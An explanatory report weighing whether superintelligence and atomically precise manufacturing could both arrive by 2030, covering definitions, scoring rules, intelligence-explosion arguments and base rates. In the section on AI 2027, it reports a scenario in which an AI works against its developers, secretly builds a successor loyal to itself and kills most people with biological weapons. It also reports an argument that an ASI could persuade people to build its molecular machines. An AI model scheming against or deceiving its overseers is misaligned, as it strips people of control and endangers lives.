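# Will superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology both arrive by 2030? Base rates, track records and how to judge the prediction

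## What the prediction claims and how it would be scored

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Atomically precise manufacturing (APM), also called molecular manufacturing or molecular nanotechnology, is a hypothetical way of making things in which nanoscale machines would put molecules in chosen places, giving the product exactly the atomic structure its designer wanted. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s (CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, 2026), and the engineer Eric Drexler described APM in books from 1986 onwards.

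Some people predict that AI companies will build ASI within a few years and that it will deliver APM almost at once, so that both exist by 2030. Others think this is very unlikely, because technologies this ambitious have seldom arrived so quickly. Still others expect ASI soon but APM only years later. How much these people disagree depends a good deal on how they define the two terms.

### Superintelligence and the milestones below it

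Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work a human can do. Definitions vary. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traces one back to 1997 and cites OpenAI's 2018 charter, which refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The choice of wording can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date in that survey was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

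The definition of ASI at the start of this section comes from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress. It also gives a more exact definition, in which the gap between an ASI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median lawyer scored 100 on some scale of legal skill and the best lawyer 150, an ASI would have to score 250, and it would need a similar lead in virtually every field. Forecasts often use two earlier milestones from the model, and a date for either is not a date for ASI. An automated coder is AI for which a leading AI company would sooner give up its human programmers than give up using AI for coding. A "top-human-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

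*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a still stricter standard. It describes a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that works perhaps ten times faster. The comparison limits the experts to the technology of 2010, because people with better tools can do more, and in the extreme case could match an ASI on any task by building one first. The system must also be general, so AlphaGo, which beat the best players at the board game Go, was never a superintelligence. On this account, the AI models of 2026 are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough even for AGI.

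Neither definition includes the ability to manipulate matter. Genewein and colleagues say that progress far beyond human level would not guarantee that an ASI could reshape matter at will with nanobots. The nanotechnology half of the prediction is a separate claim, so it needs its own definition.

### Three grades of atomically precise manufacturing

The most usable definitions come from *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (Snodin, 2022). Ben Snodin, who has a PhD in a relevant field, found the term "APM" too vague and split it into three grades.

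| Grade | What it means | Known example |
|---|---|---|
| Core APM | Nanoscale, atomically precise machines mechanically assemble small molecules into useful, atomically precise products | Ribosomes |
| Complex APM | Very stiff machines of this kind work in a vacuum at many operations a second and feed larger and larger assembly systems, up to products a metre across and beyond | None |
| Consequential APM | Complex APM makes a wide range of complex, very high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, and each kilogram of machinery turns out a kilogram of product in three days or less | None |

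Ribosomes, the parts of living cells that make proteins, join small molecules called amino acids into chains. Both a ribosome and the protein it makes have a definite atomic structure, which is all that core APM requires. Ribosomes therefore show that core APM, the lowest grade, is possible. They don't show this for the other two grades because they make only proteins, and Snodin notes that no comparable existence proof is known for those grades.

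Some ordinary products already meet the cost threshold. A 1.5 kg laptop that sells for $1,500 costs $1,000 per kilogram. Combining that price with the required range, performance and speed would be new. If machinery can make its own weight in new machinery every three days, and all its output goes into growth, its total weight doubles every three days and one kilogram becomes about a tonne in a month. Drexler's figures are much stricter, at $1 per kilogram and three hours, and would shorten that month to 30 hours. Snodin chose the lower bar because it already implies an enormously powerful technology.

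"Advanced nanotechnology" is slightly wider than APM. It covers any nanoscale technology that can match or exceed what consequential APM can manufacture, even if its machines are soft or work by some other principle. The difference matters, as Snodin guessed that if advanced nanotechnology existed in 2040, there would be a roughly 80% chance that it looked unlike complex APM. The term also doesn't require a "universal assembler" able to make every possible object. Drexler told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, that APM does not include one.

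Most of what people call nanotechnology today would not count towards the prediction. The term usually covers research on things between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Carbon nanotubes are a material with remarkable properties, but they do not assemble other products. Modern chips have features a few dozen atoms wide, but room-sized machines make them by patterning whole surfaces with light, without placing each molecule, and a chip factory cannot switch to making engines or medicines.

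### Two readings of "by 2030"

Some forecasters set the deadline at the start of 2030 and others at the end. Barnett's (2020) question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, closes on 31 December 2029. Manifold's play-money betting market *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?* also stops at 1 January 2030, and it stood at 13% in May 2026. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critical essay, reproduces a panel question that refers to "the end of 2030".

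From early December 2026, the first reading leaves about 37 months and the second about 49, a third more. From here on, "by 2030" means on or before 31 December 2030, with a note wherever a forecast stops a year earlier.

### The forecaster's vocabulary

Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen by 1 June, and has finished two of the last ten kitchens on time. The base rate, or how often events of this kind have happened in the past, is 20%. Those ten kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. Using every kitchen in the city as the reference class might give 50%, and the homeowner can't choose between the two classes by arithmetic alone. A homeowner who estimates 20% from the builder's record is taking the outside view, while one who estimates 80% after studying the plans and seeing the cupboards stacked in the hall is taking the inside view.

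Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that anyone can look impressively calibrated by predicting a 50% chance of heads whenever a fair coin is tossed.

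The prediction is that ASI and advanced nanotechnology will both arrive by 2030, so its probability is a joint probability, the chance that two things both happen. This equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second *given the first*. For example, if a train has an 80% chance of running on time, and a passenger whose train is on time has a 90% chance of making the connection, then the chance that the train is on time and the passenger makes the connection is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. A joint probability can never exceed the chance of either event alone.

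### Keeping score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability, from 0 to 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Some publications add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores 0.9², or 0.81, and one who gave it 5% scores 0.0025. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.9025. A forecaster who gives 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

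Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to announce the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and announces *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster cannot control the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 60% and says 60% can expect a score of 0.24, while saying 100% raises the expected score to 0.40, which is worse. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. It does not adjust for difficulty, so scores compare people fairly only when they have answered the same questions.

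A single outcome can still help us judge between two forecasters who disagree sharply. If one gives an event a 90% chance, the other gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen, that outcome was nine times as likely under the second forecast (90%) as under the first (10%). Someone who initially found the two forecasts equally credible should now favour the second by nine to one.

A single miss at 60%, by contrast, is weak evidence against the forecaster, because events with a 60% chance fail two times in five. If a rival said 40%, the miss favours the rival by only three to two (0.6 to 0.4). Exposing a bad forecaster at this level takes a run of cases. If the 60% figure were right, ten independent forecasts would all fail about once in 10,000 times. But ten forecasts that all depend on ASI arriving by 2030 will tend to fail together, so ten such misses are much closer to one piece of evidence than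 to ten.

### What a fair resolution rule would need

None of this works unless people can agree afterwards on what happened. Muehlhauser found many old forecasts that nobody can mark right or wrong, such as one from 1964 that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. "Superintelligence and nanotechnology by 2030" is, as it stands, nearer to the 1964 kind. A fair rule would need four things:

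- a test for ASI
- a test for APM
- a judge
- a date

The test for ASI is probably the hardest to write, because nobody can hire tens of thousands of experts for ten years to provide a comparison. By contrast, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* gives a precise list for AGI: pass a type of Turing test (holding a conversation that judges take for a human's), score 90% on a set of language puzzles, reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, and learn an old Atari game from less than 100 hours of play. A system could do all four and be nowhere near ASI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* similarly argues that a Metaculus definition that includes robotics is too lax because it leaves out long projects and new scientific insight, though it is also too strict because robotics lags behind.

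A better starting point is the AGI definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It requires an AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance. A test for ASI could use the same structure but require the AI to beat the best people in each field by a wide margin, on tasks the judges choose beforehand.

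The main risk in scoring APM is choosing a test set at the wrong level. Manifold's *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?* concerns core APM, and one of its criteria is protein with no more than one wrong amino acid in 10,000, which is close to what living cells already make. The Feynman Grand Prize, a $250,000 award that the Foresight Institute created in 1995, is much more demanding. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), entrants must build a robotic arm that fits inside a 100-nanometre cube and makes 1,000 movements a second for a minute, accurate to 0.1 nanometre, as well as a tiny device that adds 8-bit numbers. They must also provide 32 copies of each for the judges to test to destruction. The prize is still unclaimed, according to the Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes* page. A winning arm would not have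 to manufacture anything, so a win would be a strong warning sign but would still fall well short of advanced nanotechnology.

Snodin's consequential grade is the right level, but "a wide range" of products doesn't specify how many. The scoring rule should name several dissimilar products in advance, then measure cost, speed and performance, regardless of the underlying mechanism. A public report and validation by at least two independent expert groups, as in Manifold's *After a superintelligent AI is created, how long will it take*, would be a sensible standard of proof.

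Forecasters have tried several kinds of judge. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a 2022 tournament in which one question depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. That is simple, but it means forecasters are partly predicting one man's opinions. *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) provides for a committee to write the detailed procedures for a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029. That committee appoints three human judges, and the Long Now Foundation announces the winner, as Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* explains. Metaculus sends disputes to the question's author and two AI experts.

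The Forecasting Research Institute lets a majority of its panel decide whether AGI exists, which limits the influence of any one eccentric judge. Such questions need careful wording, however. The panel question about the end of 2030 was about the *percentage of panelists* who would pick each scenario, so somebody certain that 40% would pick "rapid progress" should answer 40%, while giving almost no chance to a majority picking it. For the double prediction, believers and doubters would do best to agree now on a panel to judge the AI half and independent laboratories to judge the manufacturing half.

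The scoring rule must specify what has to happen by the deadline, because a company might build an ASI in secret, or a panel might take a year to agree on whether a publicly known machine qualifies. Metaculus uses the date when the developers publicly describe the system, even if the judges rule later. The same approach would suit both technologies, with a public demonstration required on or before 31 December 2030 and time allowed afterwards for checking. The judges should also record a separate date for each technology. If ASI arrived in 2029 and APM in 2032, the joint prediction would fail, but it would have been right about ASI and wrong about the lag between the two.

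## The case that both will arrive by 2030

People who expect both technologies by 2030 predict a chain of events. AI takes over AI research, and progress speeds up until somebody has an ASI. Its owners run a huge number of fast copies, which get through decades of science in a few years. APM breaks no known law of physics, so the copies learn to build it, among other things. Different authors argue for different steps, and several of them wouldn't accept the 2030 date.

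### How AI research could speed itself up

The case starts with an argument from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far outdid the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, its successor could do the same, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought that the survival of humanity depended on building such a machine early.

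In the modern version, AI can set off the process once it can do the work of AI researchers, even if it doesn't surpass everybody at everything. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story offered as a forecast, measures AI's effect as a multiplier on software progress. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The story's fictional company reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and, in one version of the story, 200 by February 2028.

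Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly, and each improvement might be harder to find than the last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates the problem with the photocopier. The first successful plain-paper copier saved trips to the library for researchers, including those designing the next copier, but this feedback loop died out almost at once.

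AI research would fizzle in the same way if the first automated researchers doubled the performance of the next generation, that generation produced only a 1.5-fold gain, and the gains kept shrinking. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double performance, many times over. Studies of past software suggest that it usually does. On that basis, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance of a self-sustaining loop, which is much too low for the chain to be a confident prediction.

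The loop also depends on how much improvement is still possible. If research at its ordinary pace would reach its limits in five to ten years, research 100 times faster would reach them in 18 to 37 days and then stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the limits are far off. They estimate that today's language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood, and they doubt that the brain is close to the best possible design.

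*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, describes two bottlenecks that sceptics expect to make the feedback cycle long and slow. AI companies might run short of computing power, and the wider economy might be slow to use AI because factories take time to build and regulations get in the way. A feedback loop that runs on software alone avoids the second bottleneck, because it takes place inside data centres that already exist. If the gains come from better algorithms, it may avoid much of the first as well.

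This is why people who hold this view think the step from automated research to ASI could be short. In *AI 2027* it takes about a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a policy paper, says more cautiously that automation might soon set off an explosion that compresses years of progress into months or less, though much remains uncertain.

### A century in a decade

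An ASI would be software, so its owners could copy it. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which 300,000 copies of the leading AI work at 60 times human speed in autumn 2027. That is equivalent to 18 million people, compared with roughly ten million human researchers worldwide. By mid-2028 in the scenario, the copies think about 200 times as fast as people, so each does about a century of thinking in six months.

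The best-known estimate of how much technology all that thinking would produce is MacAskill and Moorhouse's "century in a decade". They ask readers to imagine that everything science and engineering would produce by 2125, at the pace of the last hundred years, arrives within ten years instead. If the same thing had happened from 1925, the first moon landing would have come in 1929, and the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

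MacAskill and Moorhouse begin by estimating that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year. If companies used both gains to run more copies, they could run about 25 times as many each year as the year before, an increase of 2,400%. Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year, and 2,400 divided by 4 is 600.

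Even if AI's contribution to research grows quickly, it adds little to total research effort while it is small. The turning point in the argument is parity, when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers combined. After that, total research effort grows at close to the same rate as AI's contribution.

The next step turns research effort into technology, with a standard formula from the economics of growth:

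growth rate of technology = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and β at 2.4, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. When research effort grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

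A century of progress in a decade means ten times that rate. Research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, since 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is 10. Because ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year to hold the new pace. That multiplies it by another 29 over ten years, for a total increase of about 620-fold. If effort grows steadily without the initial jump, it has to double roughly every year, or increase about a thousandfold over the decade.

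MacAskill and Moorhouse compare that requirement with two scenarios for the ten years after parity:

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | No growth | 2 times a year |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times a year | 5 times a year |
| Computing power for running models | 2 times a year | 2.5 times a year |
| AI research effort | 5 times a year | 25 times a year |
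| AI research effort over ten years | About 10 million times | About 100 trillion times |

Even the conservative column, which assumes no self-sustaining software loop, overshoots the thousandfold requirement by a factor of 10,000. In the formula it yields more than 300 years of progress in ten. (A later passage of the paper gives the conservative total as ten billion, but ten million is what five times a year produces.)

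The formula leaves out the laboratories and experiments that real research needs, and the time these take is the main reason other forecasters expect nanotechnology years after ASI. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement tenfold, to 10,000. They expect AI to design much better experiments, learn more from existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could arrive even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, provided that fields like mathematics and computer science advanced enough. That is a fair defence of the average, but it gives little support to the prediction about APM, because a century of progress made up largely of theorems and software might include no new way of making things.

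The dates are also a problem. The decade in question starts soon after parity, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a few years might pass before extra research effort shows up as technology, so the end of 2030 would fall early in that decade. If parity came at the end of 2027, to take a date for illustration, the same formula run for three years instead of ten, with no allowance for experiments, would give about 20 years of progress by the end of 2030 at the conservative rate and nearly a century at the aggressive rate. APM by 2030 therefore probably requires the fast assumptions, even though the broader claim of a century of progress in a decade holds under slow ones.

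### From superintelligence to molecular machines

Fast research can deliver atomically precise manufacturing (APM) only if APM is possible. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that it is, because living cells already contain machines made of molecules, and these obey the same physical laws as everything else. Enzymes cut and splice DNA, a rotary motor drives bacteria through water, and ribosomes build proteins from instructions on strands of RNA. Drexler expected biochemists to use proteins as the motors, bearings and moving parts of tiny robot arms that could handle individual molecules, and he expected more capable machines to follow.

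His later book *Nanosystems* made a narrower and more careful case. According to conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2015), it aimed to show that a range of manufacturing systems was feasible in principle, with fewer input materials and applications than in the earlier book.

When Drexler wrote *Engines*, nobody could predict how a long natural protein would fold, and some biochemists despaired of designing proteins soon. He replied that they were confusing science with engineering, because an engineer can choose proteins that fold predictably and doesn't have to explain the natural ones. AI has since made great progress on explaining the natural ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. Believers can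 reasonably see this as a small preview of what ASI would do. But APM has not followed, so protein structure was evidently not the only obstacle.

Drexler tied nanotechnology to AI from the beginning. *Engines* describes "automated engineering", in which computers turn a broad specification into a detailed design with little or no human help. This would speed up the design of molecular machines, which have far too many parts for people to work out one by one. The book also describes "design ahead", in which engineers use known science to design things they don't yet have the tools to build. If an ASI had finished its designs before the first molecular assembler worked, a full range of products could follow soon after.

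The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, has made a similar argument about products. It expects design to be perhaps the largest cost once nanofactories exist, and suggests that machines could design new products thousands of times faster than teams of human engineers. These machines would not need the full range of human thought. Nanofactories could in turn give them much better computers, so each technology would speed up the other.

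Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has done more than anyone to argue that the step from ASI to nanotechnology could be quick. He built on Good's explosion in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which treats it as a question about the returns from reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence. His argument about nanotechnology concerns what an ASI could do with equipment that already exists. Commercial laboratories make DNA to order, and cells or cell extracts can turn DNA into proteins. In general terms, the argument runs like this:

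1. The ASI works out which proteins would assemble themselves into a simple molecular machine.
2. It orders the DNA and pays or persuades somebody to make and mix the proteins.
3. The first machines, which are soft and work in water like those in a cell, build stiffer and more capable ones.
4. After a few such generations, the machines no longer depend on biology.

On this view an ASI doesn't have to wait for a new kind of factory, because it can start with ribosomes. The self-assembly in the first step has good precedents. By the time of *Engines*, biologists had separated ribosomes into more than 50 protein and RNA molecules, mixed these in a test tube and got working ribosomes back. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see synthetic biology as one possible route to APM.

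The third and fourth steps have no such precedent, because ribosomes prove only that core APM is possible. Yudkowsky answers that an ASI could get the designs right by reasoning and simulation, with few failed attempts. This claim is one of the main points on which he and his critics disagree.

### What *AI 2027* has happening by 2030

*AI 2027* is the most detailed published story in which ASI arrives before 2030. During 2027, a fictional American company automates its own research, China steals one of its models, and the company's staff find signs that their best AI is working against them. A committee then votes on whether to keep using it, and the story has a different ending for each outcome.

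| | If the company races on | If the company slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | The AI secretly designs a successor that is loyal to it | The company shuts the AI down and builds safer models |
| 2028 | The successor is far beyond human geniuses in every field by mid-year, and factories make a million robots a month by December | Superintelligence arrives in April, and new factories fill with robots |
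| 2029 | Most diseases have cures, and robot factories spread across the world | Fusion power, quantum computers and flying cars arrive, along with cures for many diseases |
| 2030 | The AI kills almost everybody with biological weapons | Countries join a US-led world government, and people begin to settle the solar system |

Neither ending mentions APM or nanotechnology. The closest thing in the slowdown ending is a note suggesting that new metal printers might make tiny objects far more precisely than today's. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues observe that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, that plants and insects can double in weeks, and that bacteria reproduce in hours. They suggest that a robot economy might *eventually* look like a new kind of algae that doubles twice a day and feeds floating factories. This could well count as advanced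 nanotechnology. But its growth would be about 10,000 times faster than today's, while the story's economy speeds up only about 30 times, so they seem to place it after 2030.

The title *AI 2027* is also easy to misread. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their medians (the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived) were somewhat later. One of them, Eli Lifland, recalled on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that when the writing began, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 for AGI but perhaps 2030 for superintelligence. A forecaster with a 2030 median for superintelligence gives it around a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year, and the chance of both superintelligence and APM arriving by then has to be lower.

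### Who has predicted both

No prominent forecaster appears to have published a probability that ASI and advanced nanotechnology will both arrive by the end of 2030. It is also hard to find anyone with an established reputation who says plainly that both will exist by then.

Drexler may have come closest to predicting this. Compute!'s *Editor's Notes* (1987) reported that within 20 years, "give or take a decade or two", he expected advances in molecular engineering and AI to together produce a machine that makes whatever its owner asks for. The far end of that range is 2027. However, the magazine was paraphrasing him, and the AI he had in mind needn't have been superintelligent by today's definitions.

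Ray Kurzweil, probably the best-known forecaster of both technologies, does not predict that both will arrive by 2030, although he is often thought to. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects AI to reach human level by 2029, which is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. He expects nanorobots to connect the brain to computers in the cloud in the 2030s, too late for the prediction. He dates the Singularity, when people who have merged with AI become vastly more intelligent, to 2045.

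MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades and could do so in well under one, but they don't commit to 2030 either. They list APM as only one of the technologies that might follow.

Many other people predict ASI alone. In late 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams reported that he expected coming models to automate AI research and speed up work in biology, weapons and economics. He did not mention nanotechnology, so he should not be counted as a supporter of the double prediction, and neither should the many executives who talk in the same way. Most of the support for that prediction comes from combining one author's forecast of ASI with another's account of what ASI could build. Whoever combines them has to add their own estimate of the lag between ASI and advanced nanotechnology.

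### Why believers reject base rates

People who expect both technologies by 2030 usually accept that ambitious technologies have nearly always taken decades, but they deny that this history applies. Past technologies were developed at the speed of human research, so their record would be a poor guide to what follows if superintelligence made research faster. Suppose that technologies like APM normally take 50 years to go from a sound design to a working product. If research ran ten times faster, the same work would take five years, and if it ran a hundred times faster, six months. The arrival date then depends on how much faster research becomes, which can't be estimated from a list of past technologies.

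Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting the course of a third world war, except that superhuman AI would be an even larger departure from past cases. They also point out that the world economy now doubles about every 20 years, after growth sped up by several orders of magnitude since early human times. Anyone who relied on a base rate from just before one of those accelerations would have missed it. They say that asking how fast a robot economy could grow is like asking the inventors of the steam engine how quickly a modern car factory could produce its own weight in cars.

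The argument is stronger for APM than for ASI, because the speed-up can't help until AI is good enough to cause it. Until then, people have to build that AI at roughly the old pace, with whatever help current models give them, so the record of earlier ambitious projects still bears on the ASI half of the prediction. Believers also use history more than they admit. Their estimate of a century of progress in a decade depends on β, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the value they use for β comes from data on research and productivity between 1930 and 2015. In effect, they have replaced one reference class, ambitious technologies, with another, the long-run relation between research effort and progress.

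## The case for a very low probability, from base rates

Sceptics start from history, which believers set aside. Ambitious technologies have taken decades to arrive and decades more to change how people live. A forecaster should therefore start with a low probability that two of the most ambitious technologies ever proposed will both arrive within about four years, and can raise it if there is good evidence about AI or molecular machines in particular. Superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, often start with base rates and then adjust for specific evidence. One of them, Malcolm Murray, reasons this way about AI by the end of 2030.

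### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known account of why AI might change the world slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect its effects to take decades to arrive, as the effects of earlier inventions did. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

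In a 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described four stages in how a technology develops and spreads. Researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with the products, and finally whole organisations and industries reorganise and laws change. The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners first tried replacing the steam engine with electric power and keeping everything else the same, which did not work. It took 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever a machine needed it, so factories could be laid out around the assembly line, with new ways of training and hiring workers to match.

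AI was spreading in this uneven way when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

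None of this depends on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving quickly, so a new model's performance neither supports nor refutes their view. They also don't expect self-improving AI to become superintelligent, because they think many of the limits on building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, and an AI can't remove those by improving its own design.

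They also argue that the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent because human ability depends more on tools than on biology, so better AI makes people more capable too. They predict, for example, that AI will not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained teams of people using simple software. This is a fair objection to loose definitions of superintelligence. Google DeepMind's definition avoids it by comparing AI with human experts limited to the technology of 2010.

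By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at some leading companies, which many people took as a sign that an intelligence explosion was near. Narayanan disagreed in a September 2026 post. He recalled that a year earlier, people had expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they release software moderately faster and still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are much better off. Narayanan thinks we should, by default, expect similar results in AI research. He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and that AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and has similar ideas.

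In his conference talk, however, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as self-improving AI. That is a large exception, because the prediction for 2030 is that such a break will happen. In Asterisk's joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They disagree about whether strong AGI is coming soon and what would follow.

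Slow adoption is also weaker evidence against the prediction than it first appears. If a company demonstrated an ASI in 2030, the AI half of the prediction would come true even if no hospital or factory had yet reorganised around it. Slow adoption counts more against advanced nanotechnology, which has to make a wide range of products cheaply and quickly. That takes development well past the first laboratory success.

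Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities, so anyone who wants one for 2030 has to get it by counting past cases. In a 2024 essay (listed in *At a glance*), they argue that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

### Which cases to count

There are at least five plausible reference classes, and they give very different answers.

| Reference class | Record | Rough chance of success in four years |
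|---|---|---|
| Bold technologies promised within five years | For illustration, no successes in 20 to 100 promises | 1% to 4.5% |
| Technologies that changed the pace of economic growth | Farming and industry, in about 12,000 years | 0.07% to 3% |
| Predictions of a transformed world | Depends on who chooses the predictions | No usable figure |
| Crash engineering programmes | One success within four years, out of four programmes | 33% |
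| Trends in computing power | Human-level machines around 2028 | Better than even, if the trend sets the date |

Sceptics like to cite broken promises about technology. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, remembers a man who is now famous in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and saying that robots would be building skyscrapers there in 18 months. Most people who follow technology could add similar stories. But these stories are weak evidence for a base rate, because people tend to forget the promises that companies kept.

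Even if every promise on the list failed, the next one still has some chance of success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating that chance amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After twenty failures, the next promise has a 1 in 22 chance, or about 4.5%, and after a hundred it has about a 1% chance. The sceptic's estimate therefore depends partly on how long the sceptic spent looking for failures.

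Predictions of a transformed world have a worse problem, because a sceptic who collects only failed ones has chosen the cases by their outcome, and the success rate has to be zero. A fair class would include everyone who predicted a transformation, such as the people in the 1890s who correctly predicted that electricity would change daily life. Grading such predictions fairly is a large job, and this report covers the graded records of futurists later.

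Most lists of technologies that changed the pace of growth have only two: farming, about 12,000 years ago, and industry, about 250 years ago. Two in 12,000 years is one in 6,000 a year, or 0.07% over four years. But when people invented farming, technology hardly changed from one century to the next. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, instead assumes that the chance of such a technology in any year is proportional to the technological progress made that year. On that assumption, the same two events give an annual chance that could be as high as 1 in 130, or about 3% over four years, which is about 46 times the first estimate.

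Crash programmes suggest a higher probability. The Manhattan Project was founded in 1942 and set off an atomic explosion in 1945, and Apollo put people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal in 1961. With only those two cases, Laplace's rule gives the next programme a 75% chance of success. But people remember those two programmes because they worked. President Nixon's "war on cancer" began in 1971 and did not defeat cancer, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, spent a decade developing intelligent computers that never took over the industry. Adding both failures lowers the estimate to 50%. Only the Manhattan Project succeeded within four years, so the estimate for a deadline as close as 2030 is 33%.

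These programmes also built on earlier results. Physicists had already split the uranium atom, and a rocket had already carried a man into orbit. People who expect ASI soon think AI companies are in a similar position today, with a method that works and mainly needs scale. APM has neither a proven method nor a programme of that size, so this reference class supports only the AI half of the prediction.

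Computing trends are the most favourable to believers. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power would match a human brain and extended the trend in prices. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. One passage puts human equivalence 40 years away, which means 2028.

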